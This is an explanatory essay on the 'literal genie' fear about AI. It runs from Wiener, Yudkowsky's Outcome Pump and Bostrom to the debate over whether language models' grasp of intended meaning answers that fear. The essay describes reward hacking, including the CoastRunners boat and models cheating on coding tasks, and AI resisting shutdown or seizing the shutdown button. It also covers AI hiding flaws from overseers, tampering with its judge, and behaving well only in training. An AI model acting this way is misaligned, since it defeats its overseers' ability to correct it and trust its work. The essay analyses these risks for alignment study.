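# Language models' grasp of intended meaning and the fear of AI that obeys too literally

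## What was the worry about literal genies?

People leave most of what they want out of their instructions. Someone who asks a neighbour to keep the dog quiet for an evening does not add that the dog must not be harmed. The literal meaning of a request is what its words mean apart from context and purpose. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants the listener to understand and do, including any unstated conditions. One of the oldest fears about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a powerful machine would act on the literal meaning alone and so ruin what the person wanted.

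Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have complicated this fear. They learn from vast amounts of human writing and usually work out what an instruction means. Some writers think this ability answers the fear, while others think those writers miss the point of the original argument. That argument has several versions, which differ more than their shared examples of genies and brooms suggest.

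### Midas, the broom and the bottle factory

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold but doesn't make an exception for food, so his food turns to gold too. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy ordered to fill a water barrel uses his master's magic to make a broom carry the water. He doesn't tell the broom when to stop, and when he sees the trouble, he can't remember the words to stop it. He nearly drowns before his master comes home.

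Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), turned such stories into an argument about engineering in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was thinking of machines that learn. Checkers programs of the day could outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Such machines may also act faster than anyone can follow. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In a grimmer example, a machine learns nuclear strategy from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a strategy that wins on points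 but destroys the country.

Wiener's worry applies even if the machine is neither stupid nor hostile. It requires only that people have communicated their purpose incompletely and cannot usefully interfere once the machine is running. In that case, he wrote, they had better be sure that the machine has the purpose they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he explained why incomplete instructions do so little damage in ordinary life. People mostly reach their goals by feedback, comparing how things are going with what they expected, and they can turn back in time. The omissions begin to matter when no person is in that loop. Wiener's illustration is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after machinery kills his son.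 Wiener wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to work the same way. He thought failsafe devices useful but insufficient, because engineers can build them only against dangers they have already recognised.

### The Outcome Pump

An incomplete wish may be dangerous, and in 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky used a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to explain how much a complete one would have to contain. Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

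The Outcome Pump is an imaginary device with a tiny time machine inside. It resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so that from the user's point of view the outcome simply happens. It also works by degrees. The user assigns each possible outcome a probability of reset, and with 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. In general, if an outcome $o$ would ordinarily have probability $P(o)$, and $r(o)$ is its probability of reset, the Pump makes the new probability of $o$ proportional to

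$$P(o)\,(1-r(o)).$$

A fire traps the user's elderly mother inside a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother, lets the scanner match it and pick out her whole body, and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes, and the blast throws the mother's body high into the air and away from the building.

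Invented figures can show why the formula favours this. Suppose that a rescue by firefighters, which leaves the mother 30 metres away, is ordinarily 1,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws her 300 metres. Suppose also that the user's settings let the 300-metre outcome stand 10,000 times as often as the 30-metre one. The explosion is then ten times as likely as the rescue, and the calculation takes no account of whether the mother is alive.

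The Pump does have an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. But this setting penalises only pressing the button, not the outcomes that would make the user want to press it. A burning beam falls and crushes the user as they reach for the button, and this outcome fits the settings very well because the button is never pressed.

The user could add a clause that rules out explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials end up too widely scattered. But then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck, so the user would need another clause for windows. Yudkowsky thinks this never ends because people don't carry around a list of forbidden rescues that they could copy out. They reject the explosion because they foresee that it would kill the mother, and they don't want her dead.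 A clause records the result of that reasoning for a single case. To replace the reasoning, the clauses would have to include the user's verdict on every possible course of events.

Careful thought beforehand doesn't help much, because people overlook plans they would never consider. Yudkowsky compares the user to some early biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism instead.

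Forbidding the mother's death would not be enough either, because the user also prefers some outcomes in which she lives to others. A rescue with terrible burns is worse than a safe one and better than none. A rescue in which the family dog dies is acceptable, but worse than one in which the dog survives, and a rescue in which another person dies has to be judged differently again. Each comparison depends on something else the user values, and the user can't tell in advance which of these values the Pump's path will affect. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A full description of that morality would be finite but long.

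This conclusion depends on how widely the Pump searches. It selects from every future that physics allows, including many that no human rescuer could bring about. A device that stayed close to what firefighters normally do could work with a much cruder wish, and Yudkowsky's own classification has a separate category for genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". The argument against short wishes therefore applies more to very strong optimisers than to weak ones.

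The essay also does not address comprehension. The Pump understands nothing, and the user never gives it a sentence to interpret. In 2023, a dispute broke out over what such texts had claimed, and in May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay. He writes there that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of them, and he rejects the reading that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding or predicting those values. That complexity bears on what it would take to give a machine the right goals.

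### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this failure "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains that the term describes an AI finding a way to satisfy its final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. For example, an AI given the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. John Danaher, in a summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes our surprise to human biases and filters. In his account, programmers hear the goal and think of jokes, but a machine may lack the filters that make jokes come to mind first. Bostrom then adds a clause against interfering with the facial muscles, and the AI stimulates the part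 of the brain that controls them. If the programmers change the goal to happiness, the AI implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

Bostrom granted that a superintelligent machine might know that nobody meant this. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes his answer. The AI knows what you meant, but its goal is to make you smile, not to do what you meant. On this account, the problem arises when someone writes down the goal. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmers must define it in simpler terms, down to mathematical operations, and any error in the definition becomes part of the machine's goal. Later writers call this the value identification problem, the task of giving a machine a usable function that separates outcomes people want from outcomes they do not.

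Bostrom also argued that small goals are less safe than they seem. If an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips, then even after it appears to have made ten, it will do better by counting them again than by stopping.

### The cauldron in numbers

That last point is easier to see with a formula. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017) is the transcript of a talk at Google by Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director. Soares borrows the apprentice from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and imagines that Mickey does it with a computer program. Mickey first writes an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes and that a system is built to maximise:

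$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The program then estimates the expected score of each available action and picks one with a high expected score. Because the only scores are 1 and 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron, but the program puts that probability at 0.99 because there may be a slow leak. Pouring more water would raise it to 0.999, so the broom pours. The next bucket may add only 0.0009, but the broom still pours it because nothing in the scoring counts against extra water. In an interview with Nautilus, Soares called overflowing the workshop "a great way to be extra confident" that the cauldron is full.

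Mickey's real preferences have more terms. Soares suggests −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, +0.2 if the result is funny, "and a whole lot more". To see the effect of each penalty, suppose that further pouring carries a 50% chance of a flood, and that the broom could reach the same 0.999 by forcibly keeping everyone away from the cauldron, with no flood but a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. The expected scores are as follows.

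| Action | Fullness only | Flood penalty added | Flood and death penalties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Keep pouring | 0.999 | −4.001 | −4.001 |
| Keep people away by force | 0.999 | 0.999 | −0.001 |

With the flood penalty, even a 0.1% risk of flooding subtracts 0.01, which is more than the 0.009 that the extra water adds. But the program can still gain that 0.009 in any other way, and it turns to force. The penalty for deaths rules out force too, and in this small table the broom stops. A table for a real workshop would have more rows, with harms that Mickey has not yet written a term for.

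Soares identifies a second difficulty, separate from the missing terms. Mickey wanted a bounded job, done without trying too hard. But a program that maximises a probability never reaches a level of confidence that counts as enough, so it will put unlimited effort into satisfying the formula, even if the formula has a small omission. Switching the broom off is not a simple solution, because a program that predicts a lower score after a shutdown will favour plans that prevent the shutdown. Mickey could award a point for being suspended whenever someone presses a button, but then the program has an incentive to control the pressing, which is much the same flaw the Regret Button had.

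### Three failures with different cures

These stories mix together failures that need different remedies. One is misunderstanding, where the listener forms a wrong idea of what the speaker wants. If a rescuer hears "get my mother out" and carries out somebody else's mother, better comprehension would have prevented the mistake.

Another possible cause of failure is a wrong objective. The user of the Outcome Pump knew what a good rescue was, and Mickey knew how he wanted his cauldron filled, but the formula that steered the machine left out most of what they wanted. A machine's understanding of what people want doesn't fix this by itself. It would help if someone could use that understanding to write the formula or to replace it.

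The remaining failure is disregard, in which the system correctly understands the intention but acts on something else. For example, a rescuer asked to "get my mother out" might understand the request but stop to rob the safe. Explaining the request further would not help.

As a machine with a wrong objective improves, it can come to understand what its designers meant and still disregard it. In Bostrom's example, programmers define happiness badly, and the AI later learns what they had in mind but keeps following the definition. According to a footnote to the talk from MIRI, a system may learn a great deal about human language and concepts as part of its model of the world, and use that knowledge to raise its score, without the knowledge becoming part of its objective. Disregard can also arise without a badly written formula. Soares's example is evolution, which selected brains for genetic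 fitness alone and produced people who use birth control. Training could likewise produce a machine whose goals matched its designers' objective only in the situations the training covered.

### Rewards, training and a boat race

The broom's program contains a written objective and checks it before each act. Most current AI gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs improve by some measure. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward, but the word doesn't imply that the system enjoys it. Designers choose the reward to represent what they want, so they can give the system a wrong objective here too.

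OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, in which the company's researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

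This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means earning a high score in a way the designer or user did not want. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, treats the points as a shaping reward, one given on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best, and here circling scored higher than racing. Nobody had given the boat an instruction to misunderstand, and it had no concept of a race. The case is a clear example of a wrong objective, and it shows that the failure requires neither superintelligence nor magic, though the harm was confined to a video game.

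One remedy OpenAI proposed was to let the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly all human players try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would try too, without anyone having to write "finish the race" as a formula. Language models apply a similar idea to enormous amounts of text. In pretraining, a model sees passages of mostly human writing and learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It can then imitate human writing by predicting repeatedly, adding each prediction to the text before making the next.

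Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), adjust it towards responses that people or other models prefer (preference training), and use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a test can score the result. People therefore convey what they want to a language model in more than one way. A user's request is text, which the model has had a great deal of practice with in pretraining. The reward is just a number used during training, and it can strengthen behaviour that nobody wanted even in a model that reads the request correctly. For example, current models have cheated on programming tasks.

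## Does knowing what was meant answer the worry?

Mickey had to write a formula because his broom could only take instructions in that form. Someone with a language model can type "fill the cauldron", and the model will usually infer that the person doesn't want the workshop flooded. The case for optimism starts from this difference.

1. People can now give an AI system its goal in ordinary language.
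2. The system infers the intended meaning from the words and their context, including the conditions that nobody stated.
3. The system acts on the meaning it has inferred.
4. So nobody has to write a complete objective function, and the stories of wishes gone wrong no longer describe the danger.

Few critics still deny that models can infer what a user meant. Critics doubt that a system that has worked out the intended meaning will act on it. They also doubt that objective functions have gone away just because users no longer write them.

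### Goals in plain English

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, defends the optimistic argument for one kind of system, the language agent. This is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences in a file. When something happens, the model summarises it and the program adds the summary to the file. To choose an action, the program passes the relevant sentences to the model and asks for a plan.

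The main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where Park and colleagues gave each resident a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. A language model scores each resident's memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. Nobody had written a formula for campaigning, but one resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. By evening the town was talking about his chances.

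In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, the researchers could write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and any good model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. In the boat game, they could write "Try to win the race", which gives the agent no reason to circle in a lagoon. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the same case about agents that confuse means with ends. One agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, and it kept collecting keys even when it later had more keys than chests. An agent that has the goal "open the chests" in writing can work out that spare keys are useless.

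As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, all of this requires only that the agent behave as though it had beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate the size of the benefit. They start from six propositions in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the path to a catastrophic loss of control. They use only the last four because they want the risk once someone has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They multiply the probabilities of those four to get the risk, then do the calculation twice more with three of the probabilities lowered, once by a lot and once more cautiously.

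| Step, given that the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Cautious reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that does not seek power is much harder to build than AGI that might | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
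| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The table puts their judgement into figures but adds no evidence for it. They chose to read "very substantial" as a factor of ten and "moderate" as a factor of two, so two tenfold cuts and a halving make any risk 200 times smaller. The estimates also cover only accidental failures of control. Yum, a critic, argued that an AI that obeys well is also a better tool for people who mean harm, and Kirk-Giannini answered that the paper had never claimed to reduce that danger.

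A more serious difficulty is that an objective function still shapes how the agent responds to its English goal. The goal is an input to a network, and the developers chose the scores used to train the network's responses. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe how such training can go wrong. An agent trained on human approval to grasp a ball instead held its arm between the camera and the ball, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. The two also report that language models trained on approval tend to tell users what the users seem to want to hear. A language agent built on such a model inherits the effects of this training.

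Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether the inner model might have aims of its own. They imagine a future GPT-10 that slips its private goals into a plan for a Valentine's Day party, and they give two reasons why this is unlikely. First, nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it would not know which answers served its purposes. Second, the model does not change while the agent runs, so any long scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory file, where people could read it. The first reason no longer applies to most agents, because developers now train models to use tools and carry out long tasks, and routinely tell the models that they are doing so. The second reason is better, but it depends on the written plan matching what the model will actually do.

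A reader of the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini entered in an essay contest raised a related concern. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had worked on a similar way of building a capable system out of many calls to a weaker model. He had worried about attacks on the weaker model and proposed demanding protections against them. The reader asked why language agents should need less protection.

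Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hardest case is a language agent running a deep-sea submersible, mining the seabed out of contact with anyone. It meets an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life, which the mining harms. They admit that the agent might keep mining, and reply that a human might too. But the case also shows a limit of inferring intent, because the person who gave the order never thought about such creatures and there may be no intended meaning to recover. The agent would have to judge what that person would want if they knew about the creatures, and this could depend on nearly anything people value, as Yudkowsky said of wishes in general.

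The argument also applies only while the most capable systems are built around language models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that need practical know-how, and they accept that investment would move to reinforcement learning if it worked better. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a change of paradigm, which could remove the language model altogether.

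### What Barnett claimed about GPT-4

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made a narrower argument in 2023. He agreed that MIRI's writers had never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, but he read them as expecting two separate difficulties. One was making an AI care about the right thing. The other was the value identification problem, which he described as writing an explicit function whose judgements of outcomes match ordinary people's fairly well. He quoted Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

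Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could state openly which outcomes are good and which are bad nearly as well as an average person, provided the outcomes were described in text. He concluded that the value identification problem was easier than MIRI had made it sound and that GPT-4 was probably on the path to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as humans. He expected that people would soon be able to show a model an outcome in pictures as well as words, ask whether it was good, and use the answers as the function.

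"Openly" matters because a machine may understand what people value and still lie about it or keep silent, which would make its understanding useless to a programmer. A function returns a value whenever it is called, and a programmer can connect it to another program. Mickey's program, for example, could describe each predicted outcome to the model and use the rating it returned, so he would not have to think of every possible harm and add a penalty for it. Floods, injuries and locked-out colleagues would all get low ratings, even if he had never thought of them.

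Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, that anyone had completely solved the value identification problem, or that making AI safe is easy. When a critic asked what plan he had in mind, he sketched one in which a model like GPT-4 judges an agent's work during training. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction for AI of roughly human ability, assuming someone also finds a way to make the agent adopt the judge's standard as its own.

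Barnett's best evidence that MIRI's writers regarded such a function as a large part of the problem is a reference page, apparently by Yudkowsky, on the central problem of value identification. It describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value, and it says that having one would probably solve the whole problem. The page supports Barnett's reading of the history, but it also shows how far GPT-4 was from the ideal, because GPT-4 rated descriptions that somebody had already put into words. A description of the fire that mentioned only that the mother was now outside the building, and not the explosion, would earn a high mark. Models that take images and video reduce this difficulty, but someone or something still has to choose what to show them.

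Soares made a different objection. He denied that GPT-4's answers were in a form that anyone could connect directly to a superintelligent optimiser, though he did not dispute that it could handle ordinary moral questions. Barnett asked him to name something that people can do and near-future models could not. Soares proposed training a model only on data from 1990 or earlier and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to discover that the target is too hard to name directly and then invent an indirect way of aiming at it, as several people in the field had done. He added that this would test the relevant ability only loosely. His disagreement with Barnett was about what a usable function has to be able to do, since they agreed about what GPT-4 could say.

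### The genie that knows

Long before GPT-4, people had argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand its makers. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, wrote that if a machine could not tell "maximise human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip", it would get countless other facts wrong too, such as which end of a weapon to point at an enemy. A machine that confused would be no threat. Rob Bensinger, a longtime member of MIRI's staff, replied in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", whose title became a slogan.

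Bensinger imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfill their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that this disaster must be impossible, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody made it hostile. The wisher overlooks the possibility that a superintelligence could understand the wish but choose its actions by some other standard.

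His explanation depends on the order of events. Programmers give an objective to a modest system, which he calls a seed, and the seed then improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are. They cannot tell the seed to do what they really mean, because it does not yet understand that instruction. They have to turn the instruction into code, and their mistakes end up in the code. By the time the system understands the instruction better than they do, it has been using the flawed code to choose its actions and to decide how to change itself. It could rewrite its objective to match what they meant, but it will do so only if that change scores highly under its present objective.

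The broom shows why further learning does not help. If its program learns that Mickey hates floods, pouring still scores 0.999 and stopping still scores 0.99. The discovery can affect its choice only by changing how likely the cauldron is to be full. If Mickey were likely to come back and empty the cauldron in a rage, for instance, the program would have a reason to keep him out. Barnett later pointed out that Bensinger's genie is not disobedient in the usual sense, because it follows the objective it received exactly and gives no weight to the intention behind it.

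Loosemore replied that the design is incoherent. He thought it rested on a hidden assumption, which he called the doctrine of logical infallibility. Under this doctrine, a system that reaches a conclusion and then meets evidence that its reasoning went wrong cannot take that evidence into account. It goes ahead even though it knows that its programming is bad and that the result is a catastrophe. Loosemore granted that certain planning programs would behave like this, but he thought they would do crazy things throughout their development and so would never learn enough about the world to outwit anyone. He preferred designs in which a very large number of constraints limit every goal, and in which the system can revise a goal when its results no longer make sense in context.

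The charge of incoherence goes too far, because Bensinger's genie makes no false judgement about the world. It correctly predicts that its makers will be horrified, but its objective gives their horror no weight. A system has good reason to drop a means that no longer serves its goal, but it needs another goal before it has a reason to drop the first. Loosemore's point about engineering is stronger, because people notice and fix gross failures in weak systems, and they do not have to build a system around one fixed formula. But his point does not cover a fault that stays hidden while the system is weak. If the builders correct every mistake they see, a system with the wrong objective has a reason to hide the fault until they can no longer correct it.

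Language models have reversed the order of events that Bensinger relied on, in which developers give a system its aims before it can understand them. By the end of pretraining, a model already has a good grasp of sentences such as "do what we mean", and post-training then shapes how it behaves. The model can therefore interpret the instruction while people can still retrain it. This removes the most memorable part of Bensinger's argument, that programmers must write the instruction in code for a system that cannot understand it. Post-training still has to make the model act on what it understands.

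### Predicting and preferring

A dispute over this question followed Barnett's 2023 essay. Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had overlooked his central distinction, between what a machine can predict and what it prefers. He had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict which answers people would approve of, a point he later added to his essay on wishes. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but was never impossible to build for lack of them. He did admit that he had not expected GPT-4.

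Barnett replied that he had taken care not to make the claim Yudkowsky was rejecting. A third participant then summarized the disagreement: Yudkowsky thinks human values are such a small target that a machine will not come to care about them by luck, while Barnett thinks a programmer can now point to roughly the right target with one short line of code that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair account of his side.

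MIRI's defenders argued that "Dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, yet nobody believes that phoning a friend solves any part of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Phoning a moral philosopher, they added, would be no better. They wanted a specific example of how GPT-4 would do more.

The reply was that a phone call fails for reasons that do not apply to a model's own concepts. The friend does not know the situation, could not take in all of it, is too slow to consult about every decision, and is less intelligent than the superintelligence. A language model's knowledge of what people value is part of the same network that does its planning. That knowledge uses the same information and works at the same speed as the planning, and it may improve if the model becomes more capable. One participant compared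 it to a friend who is as clever as you are and plugged directly into your brain.

This answers the comparison well, since it removes all the practical drawbacks of the phone. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model acts on what it knows. A person can know that a lie will hurt someone and still tell it, even though the same brain holds that knowledge and composes the lie. Training can more easily connect a concept to action when the model already has the concept, which is an advantage over the broom, but this doesn't show that training has made the connection.

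Predicting and preferring are also harder to tell apart in a language model, because its output is itself a prediction of what should come next. If it predicts what a helpful assistant would write, it writes the helpful answer. Some participants therefore asked Yudkowsky's side how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have them, since nobody had looked inside the network and found a separate set of motives. They thought that when developers train a model to flatter less and it then does, this is real evidence about what drives the model. Another participant was willing to say that current models do care about what people want, and thought the dispute was about whether more powerful systems would do so reliably. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model resist attempts to talk it out of its rules, without extra filters on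 its inputs or outputs.

Bensinger argued that this reliability is unlikely to arise on its own. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about economics too, so improvement in one subject tends to bring improvement in others. Nothing similar corrects a wrong preference. He imagined an AI whose builders want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it really wants to calculate digits of pi, and has worked out that making diamonds is the best way to be left alone to do so. It will make just as many diamonds in training as an AI that wants them, so testing how well it makes diamonds will not distinguish the two.

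The reply was that developers decide what counts as "reality" in training by choosing what to score. If half of a model's training consists of examples of decent behaviour, training penalises bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. As the model improves, training also corrects subtler mistakes. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will then score worse in the rare cases where a lie would be right. This answers the claim that nothing corrects preferences, but it does not help with the AI whose goal is to find digits of pi, because that AI behaves flawlessly in training. How much that case matters depends on how often training produces such an AI, and we cannot learn that from the thought experiment.

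One contribution made this a question of relative simplicity. Suppose that training tends to settle on whichever goal has the shortest description, given the concepts that the model already has, and that every extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If $K(g \mid M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe goal $g$ to a system with concepts $M$, then

$$P(g) \propto 2^{-K(g \mid M)}.$$

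In an invented example, a crude model might need 1,000 bits to describe the goal "do what people want" and 990 for "do whatever gets approval". The 10-bit difference makes the approval goal $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. A much better model might need only 30 bits and 20, so both goals are easy to describe, but the odds between them stay the same. Barnett is right that a good model makes human values easy to specify, but it makes the rival goals easy to specify as well. Nobody knows the real figures, and they could favour the goal of doing what people want. Developers can also change the odds by training on cases where the two goals call for different behaviour.

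### The same argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. By then models that follow instructions were in everyday use, and the book's argument does not depend on AI misunderstanding people. One of its main premises is that current methods will produce AI with a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to bring high scores during training. They compare this to evolution, as Soares did in his earlier talk, and conclude that an AI could learn exactly what its developers wanted without wanting the same thing itself.

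In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would keep maximising their offspring in new surroundings, whereas developers can try to do the equivalent by training and testing a system in situations unlike those it has seen. He also thought it proves little that most possible goals are bad. Most directions you can fire a gun in miss the target, but you can't tell from that how likely you are to hit it when you aim. A sympathetic critic of his review accepted the point about evolution but doubted that the companies would aim carefully enough.

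Pretraining weakens the comparison further. Natural selection worked on animals that had no concept of genetic fitness, so it could not give them a desire for fitness. A language model already has concepts of honesty, harm and obedience when post-training begins, and training can at least build on them. This makes the model more likely to end up with recognisably human aims, although people have these concepts too and still act badly.

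### A judge under pressure

Suppose everything Barnett said about GPT-4 is true, and a developer builds an agent that really does seek outcomes the model rates as good. Many critics think this agent would still be unsafe, because a model that judges ordinary cases well may fail when a much stronger system searches for whatever the model will approve.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Let the judge be right about almost every plan, but wrong about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, which are harmful and which it mistakenly gives the highest mark of all. A program that examines $n$ plans chosen at random and carries out the one with the best mark will choose a harmful plan whenever it finds one of these. The chance of that is

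$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. If the program looks at ten plans, the chance of disaster is 0.001%. If it looks at 10,000, the chance is about 1%. With a million plans it is 63%, and with ten million it is more than 99.99%. The judge is equally accurate in every case. A test on typical plans would almost certainly have found no fault with the judge, but the judge would still approve a disaster once the search was wide enough.

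So "about as good as an average person" may be a fair standard for judging ordinary outcomes but too low when the judge is the target of a powerful search. The Outcome Pump was frightening because it searched so widely, and a wide search is still frightening here, even though the judge now understands a great deal. A system that can only write text has fewer ways to exploit a small error in its judge than one that controls a robot or a factory, so a judge that is good enough for a chatbot may not be good enough for a system that controls machines.

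Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having GPT-4 check each plan for danger before the agent acts, or requiring ten copies of the model to agree. In the calculation above, a second judge whose mistakes were independent of the first one's would bring the risk at ten million plans back down to about 0.001%. But ten copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they make exactly the same ones, the extra nine don't reduce the risk. Checks by people, tests or differently trained models are more useful because they are more likely to fail on different plans.

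The calculation also assumes that the program keeps the plan with the highest mark. A system can instead generate a plan like one a sensible person would write, then carry it out. Image programs differ in a similar way. DeepDream, an older program, changed a picture to strengthen a network's response to it, and the results were bizarre. The diffusion models behind modern image generators learn what typical pictures look like, and they produce convincing faces. A language agent that simply asks its model for a plan is closer to the diffusion model, so the objection is weaker against it. The objection is stronger when developers use the model as a judge in reinforcement learning, because training then searches at length for behaviour that the judge rewards.

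Yudkowsky raised another problem in a later exchange with Barnett, who had written that a programmer could hook such a function up to an AI directly. Yudkowsky answered that a function has to exist somewhere in the physical world, for instance as a person who presses a button. An agent whose goal is to get the button pressed may discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. Barnett replied that he was more optimistic about supervision, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and people can check with the help of software that has no goals of its own. He may well be right about a proof or a computer program that comes with good tests. A plan whose effects appear years later is much harder to check, and Barnett himself listed overseeing systems more capable than people as an unsolved problem.

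It also matters which goal the agent takes from its judge. It might aim for outcomes that the judge rates highly, in which case tampering with the judge would work as well as doing the task. Or, as Barnett hoped, it might aim for outcomes that the judge would rate highly if nobody had tampered with it. A critic asked what such an agent would do if it read a paper containing harmful text that happens to fool the judge. The text fools the judge without any tampering, so the agent would have every reason to produce it. Only an agent that cared about the people the judge represents would choose not to.

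### Which failure goes away

The optimistic argument rules out one kind of failure, misunderstanding, to the extent that models really do infer what people mean. A rescuer built on a language model would not carry out the wrong person's mother because "my" was ambiguous. It would also know that she should be alive at the end, even if the request didn't list every way the rescue could go wrong.

A wrong objective is now less likely, but still possible. Users no longer have to write an objective function, and developers can use a model's judgement instead of a crude measure such as points in a game. This is a large improvement on Mickey's formula, and Barnett was right to count it as progress on a problem people had expected to be hard. But developers still have to choose what training rewards, and even a good model's judgement can become a bad target if the search for highly rated behaviour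 is strong enough.

The argument doesn't address the risk that a system will understand what was meant and disregard it, because it assumes that the system acts on its understanding. Today, Mickey could give his order to a language model in English. If the model's training had rewarded full cauldrons without checking for water on the floor, the model might know that he didn't want a flood and keep pouring anyway. Current models sometimes behave similarly when they cheat on programming tasks that they have understood.

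## How can predicting text teach a system what people mean?

In pretraining, a language model sees what people wrote but gets no separate record of what they wanted. Yet the optimistic argument depends on a system being able to tell that someone who orders a full cauldron doesn't want a flooded workshop, even when the order doesn't mention floods. Predicting text can teach this partly because people choose their words for a purpose, so their words are evidence of that purpose.

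### From words to intentions

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) repeats an exchange from a 1987 book on AI by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. They look, can't see it, and ask where it is. The answer is "In the cells of the eggplant." This is true but useless to someone who wants a drink.

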